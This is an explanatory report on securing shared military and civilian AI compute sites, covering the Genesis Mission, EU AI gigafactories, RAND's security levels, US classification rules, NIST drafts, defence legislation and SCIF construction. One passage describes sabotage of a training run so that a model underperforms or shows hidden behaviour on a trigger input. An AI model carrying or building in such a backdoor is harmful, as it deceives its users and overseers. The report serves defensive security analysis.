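# Physical and Insider Security at National AI Compute Sites Shared by Military and Civilian Users

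## Shared national compute sites, their secrets and their attackers

A dual-use site is a computing facility that serves both military or intelligence users and civilian ones. Military and intelligence users may be simulating nuclear weapons or sorting intelligence, while civilians may be modelling the climate, designing drugs or training AI models to sell. Governments let them share mainly to save money, because large machines need expensive processors, a lot of electricity and cooling, and specialists who are hard to find. AI has increased the overlap, since the same processors can train models for biologists and for an air force.

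### Ways of sharing

Military and civilian users can take turns on one machine. Operators run classified work for a period, then erase the machine's memory and storage before admitting civilian users. This makes full use of the hardware, but it is secure only if the erasure works and nobody has left anything behind in the equipment.

Alternatively, a site can run military and civilian jobs on separate machines on one campus, so the two kinds of job never share processors. The machines may still share a fence, a power supply, a cooling plant and the technicians who maintain it all.

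A federation uses common software to join many sites, and often commercial clouds (computing that companies rent out over a network), so that users in one place can use machines in another. Attackers can then target the links between the sites and the software that assigns the work, as well as the sites themselves.

The largest American example is the Genesis Mission, a federated national programme for using AI in science, run by the Department of Energy. The department is a natural host for dual-use computing because its laboratories do open research while its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes a platform that combines cloud computing with the department's own machines, draws on staff from all 17 national laboratories, and has to work in "open, restricted,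 and classified environments". Industry, universities and international partners are to take part. The factsheet is a plan that lists what the team will deliver, but it does not explain how the team will keep the environments apart.

### Clearance, need-to-know, accreditation and insiders

Classified information is information that a government has formally decided to protect because its disclosure would harm national security. The United States has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure would cause. These are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some intelligence, usually called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), also belongs to a compartment, and only people with specific approval may see it, whatever their clearance level.

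A clearance is a government decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. It does not entitle the person to see anything in particular. For that there is the need-to-know rule, under which the person's work must also require the information. A technician with a Top Secret clearance who repairs cooling pumps has no right to read the weapons data on the machine that the pumps cool. (On computers the rule is harder to enforce than on paper. An administrator with full control of a machine can usually read whatever passes through it.)

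Accreditation applies to facilities and systems, not people. An official formally accepts that a facility or system is secure enough to operate at a stated level, and takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The acceptance covers a particular set-up, so a new network link or type of machine may require a new decision.

An insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors, technicians and administrators. Most insiders never do anything wrong, and some who cause leaks do so by accident.

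### What Executive Order 14363 requires

*Executive Order 14363*, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, requires the Secretary of Energy to build the Genesis platform. The platform must include laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud environments, with enough capacity for large-scale model training.

Section 3(b) covers security in a single sentence, which requires the Secretary to run the platform to security requirements that fit its role in national security and economic competition, including the "applicable" rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Section 5(c) requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" data access processes, along with cybersecurity standards, for collaborators from outside the federal government. These must include compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules. The Secretary must also set procedures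 to ensure the highest standards of vetting and authorisation for users and collaborators.

These duties are broad, and the order does not specify a security standard, a clearance level or a test that the platform must pass before classified work begins. The word "applicable" in section 3(b) refers the Secretary to existing rules, which differ from one workload to the next. The vetting clause covers people who seek access to the Mission's resources as users or collaborators, but it does not mention vendor staff, such as an engineer who comes to replace a power supply.

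Other parts of the order encourage openness. Section 5(b) provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships at the laboratories, whose stated purposes include access to the platform. The Secretary must look for computing resources "available through industry partners", and a White House adviser must identify opportunities for international collaboration. These provisions increase the number of people to vet, though they don't conflict with strict vetting.

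### The European Union opens its computing to defence

The European Union has moved into dual-use computing through its civilian programmes. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, must by law focus exclusively on civil applications. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), in force since 23 December 2025, makes a limited exception for one funding scheme within the programme. It also gives the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing infrastructure, the express aim of supporting dual-use projects and services. Defence joins health care, education and transport on the Digital Europe Programme's list of public-interest areas eligible for help in using supercomputers and AI.

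The same regulation links defence to the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running AI models. Recital 4 of the final text in the Official Journal states that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself. The binding articles fund the gigafactories and separately open the programme to dual-use work, but they do not require any gigafactory to take military customers.

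The European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) followed in January and gave the gigafactories their legal form. It is less explicit about military use. The European Parliament (2025), whose role was only advisory, had named defence among the sectors that need such computing, but the adopted recital omits the list of sectors. Article 12b(14) nevertheless requires the governing board of the EU's supercomputing body to write specific rules for allocating the Union's share of computing time to projects "related to security".

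Most of the other users will be civilian. According to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), gigafactories will serve researchers, start-ups, industry and public authorities. The funding also suggests mostly civilian use. The Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, the participating states must at least match that, and each receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the states only match the Union's maximum, the public share is about a third, and the private consortium that runs the site has the rest.

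A gigafactory may also spread over several sites, even in several countries, if one consortium operates it and it functions as "an integrated technical entity". This arrangement is awkward to secure because the sites have separate perimeters, and sometimes fall under different national jurisdictions, but are closely connected technically.

European participation rules mainly concern nationality and control. Under the December regulation, officials can exclude companies under foreign control from sensitive dual-use calls, and can apply the same limits to the use of the resulting computers. The January regulation allows some foreign companies into a consortium if they meet requirements that protect security interests and classified information. A public body must also approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise security concerns. These controls keep out unwanted owners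 and customers, but do little to stop an employee of an acceptable European company from selling secrets.

### What there is to steal or sabotage

Classified data, including weapons designs, intelligence, and simulation results, is the most obvious target. Its loss is hard to repair because the knowledge can't be taken back from a rival intelligence service.

AI adds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the secrets these sites hold. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled out weights because they combine the results of all the costly inputs to training, and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible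 to infer from the weights. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Size helps defenders, because the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, and that much data is easier to notice on its way out than a document.

Checkpoints deserve the same protection as finished weights, though they are easier to overlook. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training so that operators can restart after a failure. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model. A long run produces many checkpoints, which may be kept on ordinary storage systems that backup staff can access. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to steal weights, and warns that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

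Training methods are smaller than model weights and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A limit on outgoing data would catch someone stealing a model's weights, but it wouldn't catch a researcher describing a training method in conversation, and some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a few minutes. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights work almost at once.

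The last target is the integrity of a training run. A saboteur could alter training data, code or hardware to make a model fail, perform slightly worse than it should, or show hidden behavior in response to a particular input. Slight damage may be the most troublesome, because training is uncertain and engineers could mistake it for an ordinary poor result. RAND's framework is of limited help here because the 2024 study does not cover integrity, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss it only where it bears on secrecy. The security levels below therefore measure protection against theft. Many of the same precautions would also hinder a saboteur, but meeting a given level does not show that a site can protect a run from sabotage.

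### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into "operational capacity" (OC) classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a corresponding security level (SL), which describes a system able to stop attacks in that class.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
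| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
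| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class on the scale includes the abilities of the classes below it. A disgruntled employee acting alone falls under OC3, but an insider whom an intelligence service has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job has the resources of OC4 or OC5 behind them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

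SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and guarded data centres. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 a developer sharply reduces the number of people with access to the weights, lets everyone else use the model only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and runs an insider-threat programme. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret and SCI material. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight.

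In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. An essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, has since proposed a national sprint to reach it, and a group called the SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for it.

The scale rests on the judgement of some 30 experts, not on measured rates of attack. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The cost figures may also become outdated. IFP's essay warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, and if a model can do the work of several specialists, a budget of $10,000 buys more than it did in 2024. The scale remains useful as a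 common vocabulary, but it is a rough predictor of whether a particular site would withstand an attack, especially at SL4 and SL5, where a military tenant is most likely to need that prediction.

### What changes when users share

A site with more users has more insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that, as a general rule, the risk of a training method being stolen or leaked rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with it. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, though others found that neither necessary nor feasible. Even users of a shared site who have no access to the weights have accounts that an attacker can take over, and a legitimate reason to be on the system. One intrusion may then expose many organisations at once, as allegedly happened at the national supercomputing centre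 in Tianjin, China.

Maintenance staff are a separate problem because they work close to the equipment. A bigger site with more kinds of machine needs more vendors, and their technicians may work on military and civilian equipment in the same week. They can do harm without a password. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. At SL3, RAND recommends monitoring and securing the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

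Tenants also have different rules. A university group expects to bring in visiting researchers and publish its results, and a company wants to keep its trade secrets from the other tenants and perhaps from the government. A military user may want phones banned from the building and every visitor escorted. If the site applies the strictest rules to everyone, civilian users lose much of what they came for. If it applies different rules to different areas, its security depends on the boundaries between them, but the Department of Energy promises in *The Genesis Mission Platform* to join computers, experiments, data and production in "a single, coordinated" system.

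The conflict extends to keeping the machines running. At SL5, security takes such strong priority over availability that engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The EU's January regulation, by contrast, requires guaranteed availability and scheduling priority for Union-funded research in the gigafactories. An operator with both kinds of tenant would have to decide in advance whose work stops when these requirements conflict.

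Sharing can also improve security. A military tenant may bring guards, vetted staff and counter-intelligence support that a university or start-up could not afford, and RAND expects developers to need this kind of government help to reach the highest level of security. But civilian users, such as a developer training a frontier model on the open side of the campus, benefit only if the protection extends beyond the classified hall to the machines they use and the people who service them.

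## Which security rules apply to which workload

At a dual-use site in the United States, the security rules for a system depend mostly on the data it handles and the organisation it serves, so two identical machines in adjoining rooms may come under different laws and officials. The rules about the data may then require a particular kind of room, lock or guard.

### Civilian systems and national security systems

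The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 covers most federal computing and makes each agency responsible for securing its own systems and those that contractors run for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the standards. Its main catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, lists more than a thousand security and privacy measures, known as controls. They include staff screening, visitor records and supplier checks, as well as passwords and encryption.

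Agencies do not apply the whole catalogue. They first rate how much harm would follow if someone read the system's data without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. The highest of the three ratings makes the system low, moderate or high impact, and a companion document, SP 800-53B, gives a starting set of controls for each level. Assessors test the controls, and then a senior official, the authorising official, decides whether to accept the risk that remains. (American policy now calls this step authorisation, but it does the job of accreditation.)

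National security systems have separate rules. Federal law defines these systems largely by their purpose, which may be intelligence, cryptology, command of military forces, weapons, or direct support for a military or intelligence mission. A military system can therefore qualify without handling classified information. Any system that does handle classified information also qualifies, but systems for payroll and similar office work are otherwise excluded. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets out how to choose controls for national security systems in its Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253).

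CNSSI 1253 uses the same catalogue of controls as the civilian rules, but it keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. A machine that simulates weapons can therefore have strict confidentiality controls without the backup equipment that a high availability rating would require. CNSSI 1253 also adds packages of extra controls, called overlays, for situations such as handling classified information. An operator that has built a hall to the civilian high-impact level already has many of the controls a military tenant requires, but still needs the overlays and the approval of an official with authority over national security systems.

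### Nuclear weapons data and cleared companies

Information about nuclear weapons has its own classification rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category in revised form. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the nuclear material that goes into them. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, even if nobody marks it secret, and stays classified until the government removes it from the category. The government has long held that this applies to private work as well as its own. In principle, a company whose AI model produced a usable weapon design could hold classified data without having signed a government contract. The courts have never finally settled how far the government can enforce its position on private work.

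The Department of Energy implements the 1954 act through numbered orders, including the 205.1 series on cybersecurity, 470.4 on the overall security programme, 471.6 on information security and 472.2 on personnel. The orders bind federal staff directly. Contractors run most of the laboratories, and their contracts require them to follow the orders. The department grants its own clearances, called L and Q. A laboratory employee who works with weapons data classified Secret needs a Q clearance, which involves an investigation like the one for a Top Secret clearance.

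Private companies that handle classified information must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which is Title 32, Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117). Before a company can be cleared, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The government then examines the company's ownership for foreign influence and clears its key managers, and the company must appoint security officers and run an insider-threat programme. For defence contracts, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects the company and authorises its classified computer systems. These duties cover only classified work, so a company with a cleared facility in one building may run its commercial business next door without following them.

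### What binds a company training on its own data

A company that trains a model on its own data, for its own customers, is outside all four regimes. No general federal rule requires it to apply a catalogue of controls, satisfy an accrediting official or vet its staff to government standards. The White House has shown little interest in changing this. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 explicitly rejects a new licensing regime for AI development in the name of security, according to the Washington Examiner's August opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

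Other laws apply to the company less directly. Trade secret law protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which gives the company a reason to secure model weights but doesn't specify how. Export controls can limit the technology that a company may share with foreign nationals, including its own employees. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, though the companies choose the measures. The European Union's AI Act more directly requires a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to provide "adequate" cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not define "adequate" in terms of guards, clearances or a particular security level.

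The company's contracts may be stricter than any of these rules. Insurers, investors and large customers can ask for audits, and a landlord can make security a condition of the lease. But the company negotiates these terms and can weigh them against price and speed.

### One campus with three workloads

Suppose the Department of Energy owns a laboratory campus with three buildings. The first has the laboratory's supercomputer, which university researchers use to model the climate. The second has a military system that trains a model on Secret data. The third is on land leased by an AI company, which is training its own frontier model there on its own machines.

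| Workload | Main rule | Who accepts the risk | Vetting required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open science project | SP 800-53, applied through the Energy Department's cybersecurity order | An Energy Department authorising official | Background checks for laboratory staff, approved accounts for outside researchers and a further review for foreign nationals; no clearance |
| Military model trained on Secret data | CNSSI 1253; also 32 CFR Part 117 if a contractor handles the data | The authorising official for the military organisation that owns the system, or DCSA if the system is a contractor's own | Secret clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and need-to-know |
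| Company's frontier run | Company policy, its lease and other contracts, and general law | The company's management; no government official | Whatever the company and its contracts require |

A cooling technician might work in all three buildings on the same morning. She needs a site pass for the science building and either a Secret clearance or a cleared escort for the military building. The third building may hold the most valuable single file on the campus, but the company decides whether to check her background there, unless the lease specifies.

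The rules change if the workload moves to a different system. If the company rents time on the laboratory's supercomputer instead, its run is subject to that federal system's controls, which the authorising official chose with the government's risks in mind, not the company's. If the military supplies Secret data for the run, the work has to move to a system accredited for Secret. Officials would probably treat the resulting weights as Secret too, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

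One model can also fall under two sets of security rules at once. When a company installs a finished model on a classified military network, that copy becomes part of a national security system, while the original stays on the company's commercial machines under the company's rules. Such arrangements are becoming common. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A foreign intelligence service that wanted only the weights would have good reason to target the original rather than the classified copy.

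### Where existing standards fall short for AI

The company in the third building could volunteer to follow a government standard, but the common ones were not written for its kind of work. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. These standards include SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2. The paper concludes that many of their controls remain essential but that the standards were not designed for AI training. Developers therefore either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, with no agreed way to prove that these work.

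Some of the gaps come from the way a training cluster moves data. Traditional defences mainly inspect traffic entering or leaving the building, at a few chosen points. Most of a training cluster's traffic runs between processors inside the building, at speeds that ordinary inspection equipment may not handle, and the networks between processors have no natural place for such equipment. Stopping a suspicious process can also leave the whole cluster idle.

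FAI also points to the management network, through which administrators start, repair and update machines, as a weak spot. Each server has a small built-in computer, the baseboard management controller, that allows remote control of the machine. An attacker who takes over the management network could spread from one server to the whole cluster. The existing standards also do not adequately cover access to model checkpoints or protection against tampering with them.

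The gap in physical security that FAI identifies matters most for a campus with a military neighbour. Outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend much protection against eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off. In the example, the military would have to consider that threat but the company would not, even though its building is perhaps a few hundred metres away and of interest to the same foreign services.

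FAI's interim advice is to start with the high-impact baseline in NIST SP 800-53B and record where AI equipment needs a substitute control. It also recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, isolating the management network, and planning for weight theft and sabotaged training. This advice is sensible, and a company could start on it at once. However, FAI reviewed documents and did not test the controls at a working site. It also assumed a data centre with one owner and one tenant, which is the easiest case. A dual-use site has the same gaps, plus the risks that come from sharing the site with other tenants, which FAI left for later work.

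### NIST's draft for AI data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan is a policy statement and creates no legal duty. It also calls for AI companies to be free of "bureaucratic red tape" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, as reproduced in the public archive AGORA), so any resulting standards are likely to be voluntary for private companies unless a contract or a new law makes them binding.

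NIST answered that call with a first draft, published on 27 July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) builds on NIST's earlier guidance on supercomputers. It covers threats that arise because AI data centres have denser processors, different software and more traffic with outside systems than scientific supercomputers do. The draft divides a data centre into four zones: an access zone where users and outside data enter, a management zone where administrators work, and two zones that hold the processors and the stored data. In an AI data centre, the access zone has much more to do than in a supercomputer, and storage may fetch documents from outside while a model is answering a question.

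The draft of SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson exclude the site perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel, and leave them to a "correlative initiative". After the introduction, they use "AI data center" to mean the computing environment alone. A claim that a site follows SP 800-239 therefore doesn't cover its fences or technicians, though a careless reader could assume it does.

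It is unclear whether the companion initiative has published anything. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a virtual workshop for 22 and 23 July 2026 that would cover facility construction, supply chains, power, and physical and personnel security. Staff of the Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which provides supercomputers for military research, helped to organise the workshop. A standard for dual-use sites would need their experience of running large machines under military rules.

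Even a finished SP 800-239 would have limited legal force. NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve their use, and private organisations are free to ignore them. In the example, the science building is the most likely of the three to be affected.

### Section 1513 and companies that sell AI to the Pentagon

Congress has tried to impose security rules on some private developers through defence contracts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year. The most relevant here, section 1513, was enacted on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, and then to make contractors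 follow it through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (the Pentagon's purchasing rules) or "other similar action".

Section 1513 applies to any organisation whose agreement with the Defense Department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting a covered AI system, so it can apply to data centre operators as well as developers. The statutory text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines a covered system as one that the department has acquired, together with its weights, source code, training data and development methods. The definition therefore includes the materials the company used to make the model as well as the copy the military uses. The section does not apply to a developer with no Pentagon agreement, however dangerous the theft of its weights would be.

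A frontier training run may finish months before the Pentagon decides to buy the model. Rules that begin with the purchase could protect the finished weights but could not undo theft or sabotage during training. The definition also leaves unclear whether the rules cover a landlord that has a contract with the AI company but none with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could solve that by requiring contractors to pass the duties on to their suppliers.

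The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring, with protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". National security systems range from unclassified equipment for a military mission to machines that hold Top Secret intelligence, and the section does not specify which kind the Pentagon should copy. Requiring "similar" protection also does not make the company's machines national security systems, so the section does not by itself require cleared staff, a government accrediting official or compliance with CNSSI 1253. The Pentagon could require something close to all of these for the strictest tier, or much less.

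The department may end up requiring less security because, before it imposes requirements, it must weigh their benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. It must also tailor them narrowly to each contractor's tasks. Some such test is reasonable, since RAND's SL5 would restrict how researchers work every day. But a contractor who wants to avoid staff vetting or an isolated network can use the test to argue against them, because the harm from delay is easy to document while the benefit of preventing a theft is a guess.

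It is hard to predict how the current Pentagon would strike the balance. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy urges officials to treat risk trade-offs as if the country were at war and sets up a board to remove barriers to speed. But Kraus also identifies cybersecurity as a safety issue on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree.

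Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, for a progress update to Congress. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, compares the section with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Pentagon scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. That scheme began with the defence act for 2020 and took until late 2025 to finalise.

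### What the Pentagon has issued since

No published version of the section 1513 framework has been found. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published after the June date, still questioned what the framework would do and did not say whether the department had sent its update. The section places no new duty on any contractor until the department amends its purchasing rules or takes a similar step.

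The neighbouring section 1512 covers the department's own use of AI. It requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Such a policy governs military users and the systems they run, so it would help the second building in the example more than the third.

Congress told the Pentagon to extend existing programmes such as CMMC, as far as feasible, when it builds the section 1513 framework. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November and would have widened the use of outside assessors. The first phase's contractor self-assessments remain in place while a task force reviews the programme (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). Self-assessment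 is a poor basis for protection similar to that of a national security system, where an official outside the company has to accept the risk. CMMC was an awkward choice even before the suspension, because its highest level is meant for unclassified information.

### The NSA's task and the 2027 bills

Kraus explains that Section 6601 of the same act instead calls for the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Covering sabotage is useful because RAND's security levels deal with theft. The NSA can also draw on knowledge of foreign spying that a private standards body lacks. But the guidance is binding only if a contract or regulation adopts it.

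A separate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, shows what such guidance might contain. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it would have the NSA recommend personnel vetting, network access controls and counter-intelligence measures. The NSA would send Congress a first report within six months and a final one within a year. The final report would include an unclassified version for industry, which would matter to companies without cleared staff because they could not read the classified one. FedScoop, another government technology news site, reported that the guidance should also identify the parts of the AI supply chain most exposed to attackers.

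The defence authorisation bills for 2027 had not become law by mid-October 2026. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate version, S. 4784, had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

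Some of the Senate proposals would directly affect shared sites. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary includes a roadmap for building private data centres on military bases, which would create more campuses like the one in the example. The bill would also create security standards for AI agents and help small contractors pay for CMMC certification. It would require the armed services to use one consistent process for accepting the risks of their computer systems, which could spare a shared site from having to satisfy several sets of military assessors who interpret the same rules differently. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department.

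Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to the House bill that goes much further. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect advanced models' weights and the core insights behind them. The Pentagon would also study whether the handling of Restricted Data offers lessons for AI, and assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project of its own to develop artificial general intelligence. Applying the nuclear approach to AI would reverse the position of the company in the third building, because its data would need protection based on what the data could do, whether or not the company had a government contract.

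Other senators have focused on requiring contractors to report. Senator Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give frontier AI contractors 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about stolen weights, foreign attempts to recruit insiders, or tampering with training data and checkpoints, and seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Banks proposed a bill covering contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still correct. The Pentagon's counter-intelligence staff need a list of people with access to look for compromised insiders. The list would be just as valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the Pentagon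 would have to guard it well.

### Accreditation in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain also starts with the classification of the data. A company that holds SECRET or TOP SECRET government material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status. As in the United States, the company must first have a government contract or sponsor. The clearance applies to a particular site, so the British system depends slightly more on the building than the American one does.

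In 2023, the Ministry of Defence began replacing formal accreditation of computer systems with an approach called Secure by Design. Specialist accreditors used to approve each system at set points, but now the project's senior responsible owner has to manage the security risk throughout the system's life. This suits AI clusters, whose hardware and software change too often for occasional approval to be reliable. Its weakness is that the person who accepts the risk also wants the project finished on time.

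Each European Union member state protects its own classified information under national law, and no single EU authority accredits sites for military secrets. The EU has separate rules for its own classified documents, with four levels from RESTREINT UE to TRÈS SECRET UE, but relies on national security authorities to clear the companies that handle them. A designated accreditation authority must then approve each computer system that will hold the information. An AI gigafactory with halls in several countries could therefore need a separate clearance in each one, under national rules that differ on vetting and inspection, before the consortium could run a classified job across the whole system.

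## Walls, alarms and shielding against electronic emissions

The most detailed public rules for secure American buildings cover the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building where people may store, discuss or process such information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), sets the same physical and technical requirements for all American intelligence agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

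Only SCI requires a SCIF, according to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which turns the intelligence rules into criteria for military builders. The military building in the campus example trains a model on Secret data, so it does not need a SCIF unless an intelligence agency adds SCI to the training data. The intelligence rules also matter to private AI developers, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts a subset of them for frontier models.

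### From the fence to the server room

Layers of security outside the SCIF make it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before he reaches it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls this "security in depth". A SCIF meets the standard if it is on a military base or in a compound with its own response force, behind a fence with controlled gates, in a building with controlled entrances, or among alarmed offices. Security in depth is required abroad but optional in the United States. A dual-use campus will normally have a fence, but a gate that admits hundreds of civilian users every day protects less than the gate of a closed base.

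Inside the building, the Department of Defense wants people to pass through increasingly restricted zones to reach the most sensitive one. The fire exit from a less secure area must not run through a more secure one. This is easy to arrange in a new building, but an operator who converts half of an existing civilian hall to military use may have to move corridors and stairs.

The SCIF is enclosed on all sides, with walls that run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling. The walls continue through the spaces under raised floors and above ceiling tiles, where data centres hide cables and pipes. Builders have to finish and paint the whole wall, even the hidden parts, which makes it easier for an inspector to spot a hole that someone has cut and patched.

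The standard SCIF wall is not very strong. It has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with insulation to muffle speech. If the SCIF has no security in depth and staff leave classified material out of safes, the builder must add steel mesh or half-inch plywood. Vault walls are at least eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where concrete is impractical.

Every opening must be protected too. Ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) generally need fixed bars or a grille, plus a hatch so that staff can check that nobody has cut them. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not cross the SCIF without special approval. A shared site therefore cannot save money by, for example, running the civilian hall's chilled water through the military hall without that approval.

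A SCIF has one main entrance, with a deadbolt and a combination lock. Emergency exits have no handles on the outside, and their alarms stay on at all times. The specifications recommend an entry vestibule where practical, to block the view from outside and muffle sound. A vestibule with interlocking doors can also stop an intruder from following an employee inside.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that, ideally, a cleared person at the door should recognise everyone who enters. Otherwise an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a personal code and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It may admit no more than one unauthorised person in 10,000 and reject no more than one authorised person in 1,000. The manufacturer certifies these rates in writing.

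### Why guards have five minutes or fifteen

When the last person leaves, staff lock the SCIF and arm the alarm. Switches on the doors must trigger before a door opens further than its own thickness. Motion sensors cover the likely ways in. Testers check them by walking four steps at a time, and the sensors must detect at least three of every four walks. A failed sensor also sets off the alarm, and the system needs 24 hours of backup power. If the system stops working, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch it from outside.

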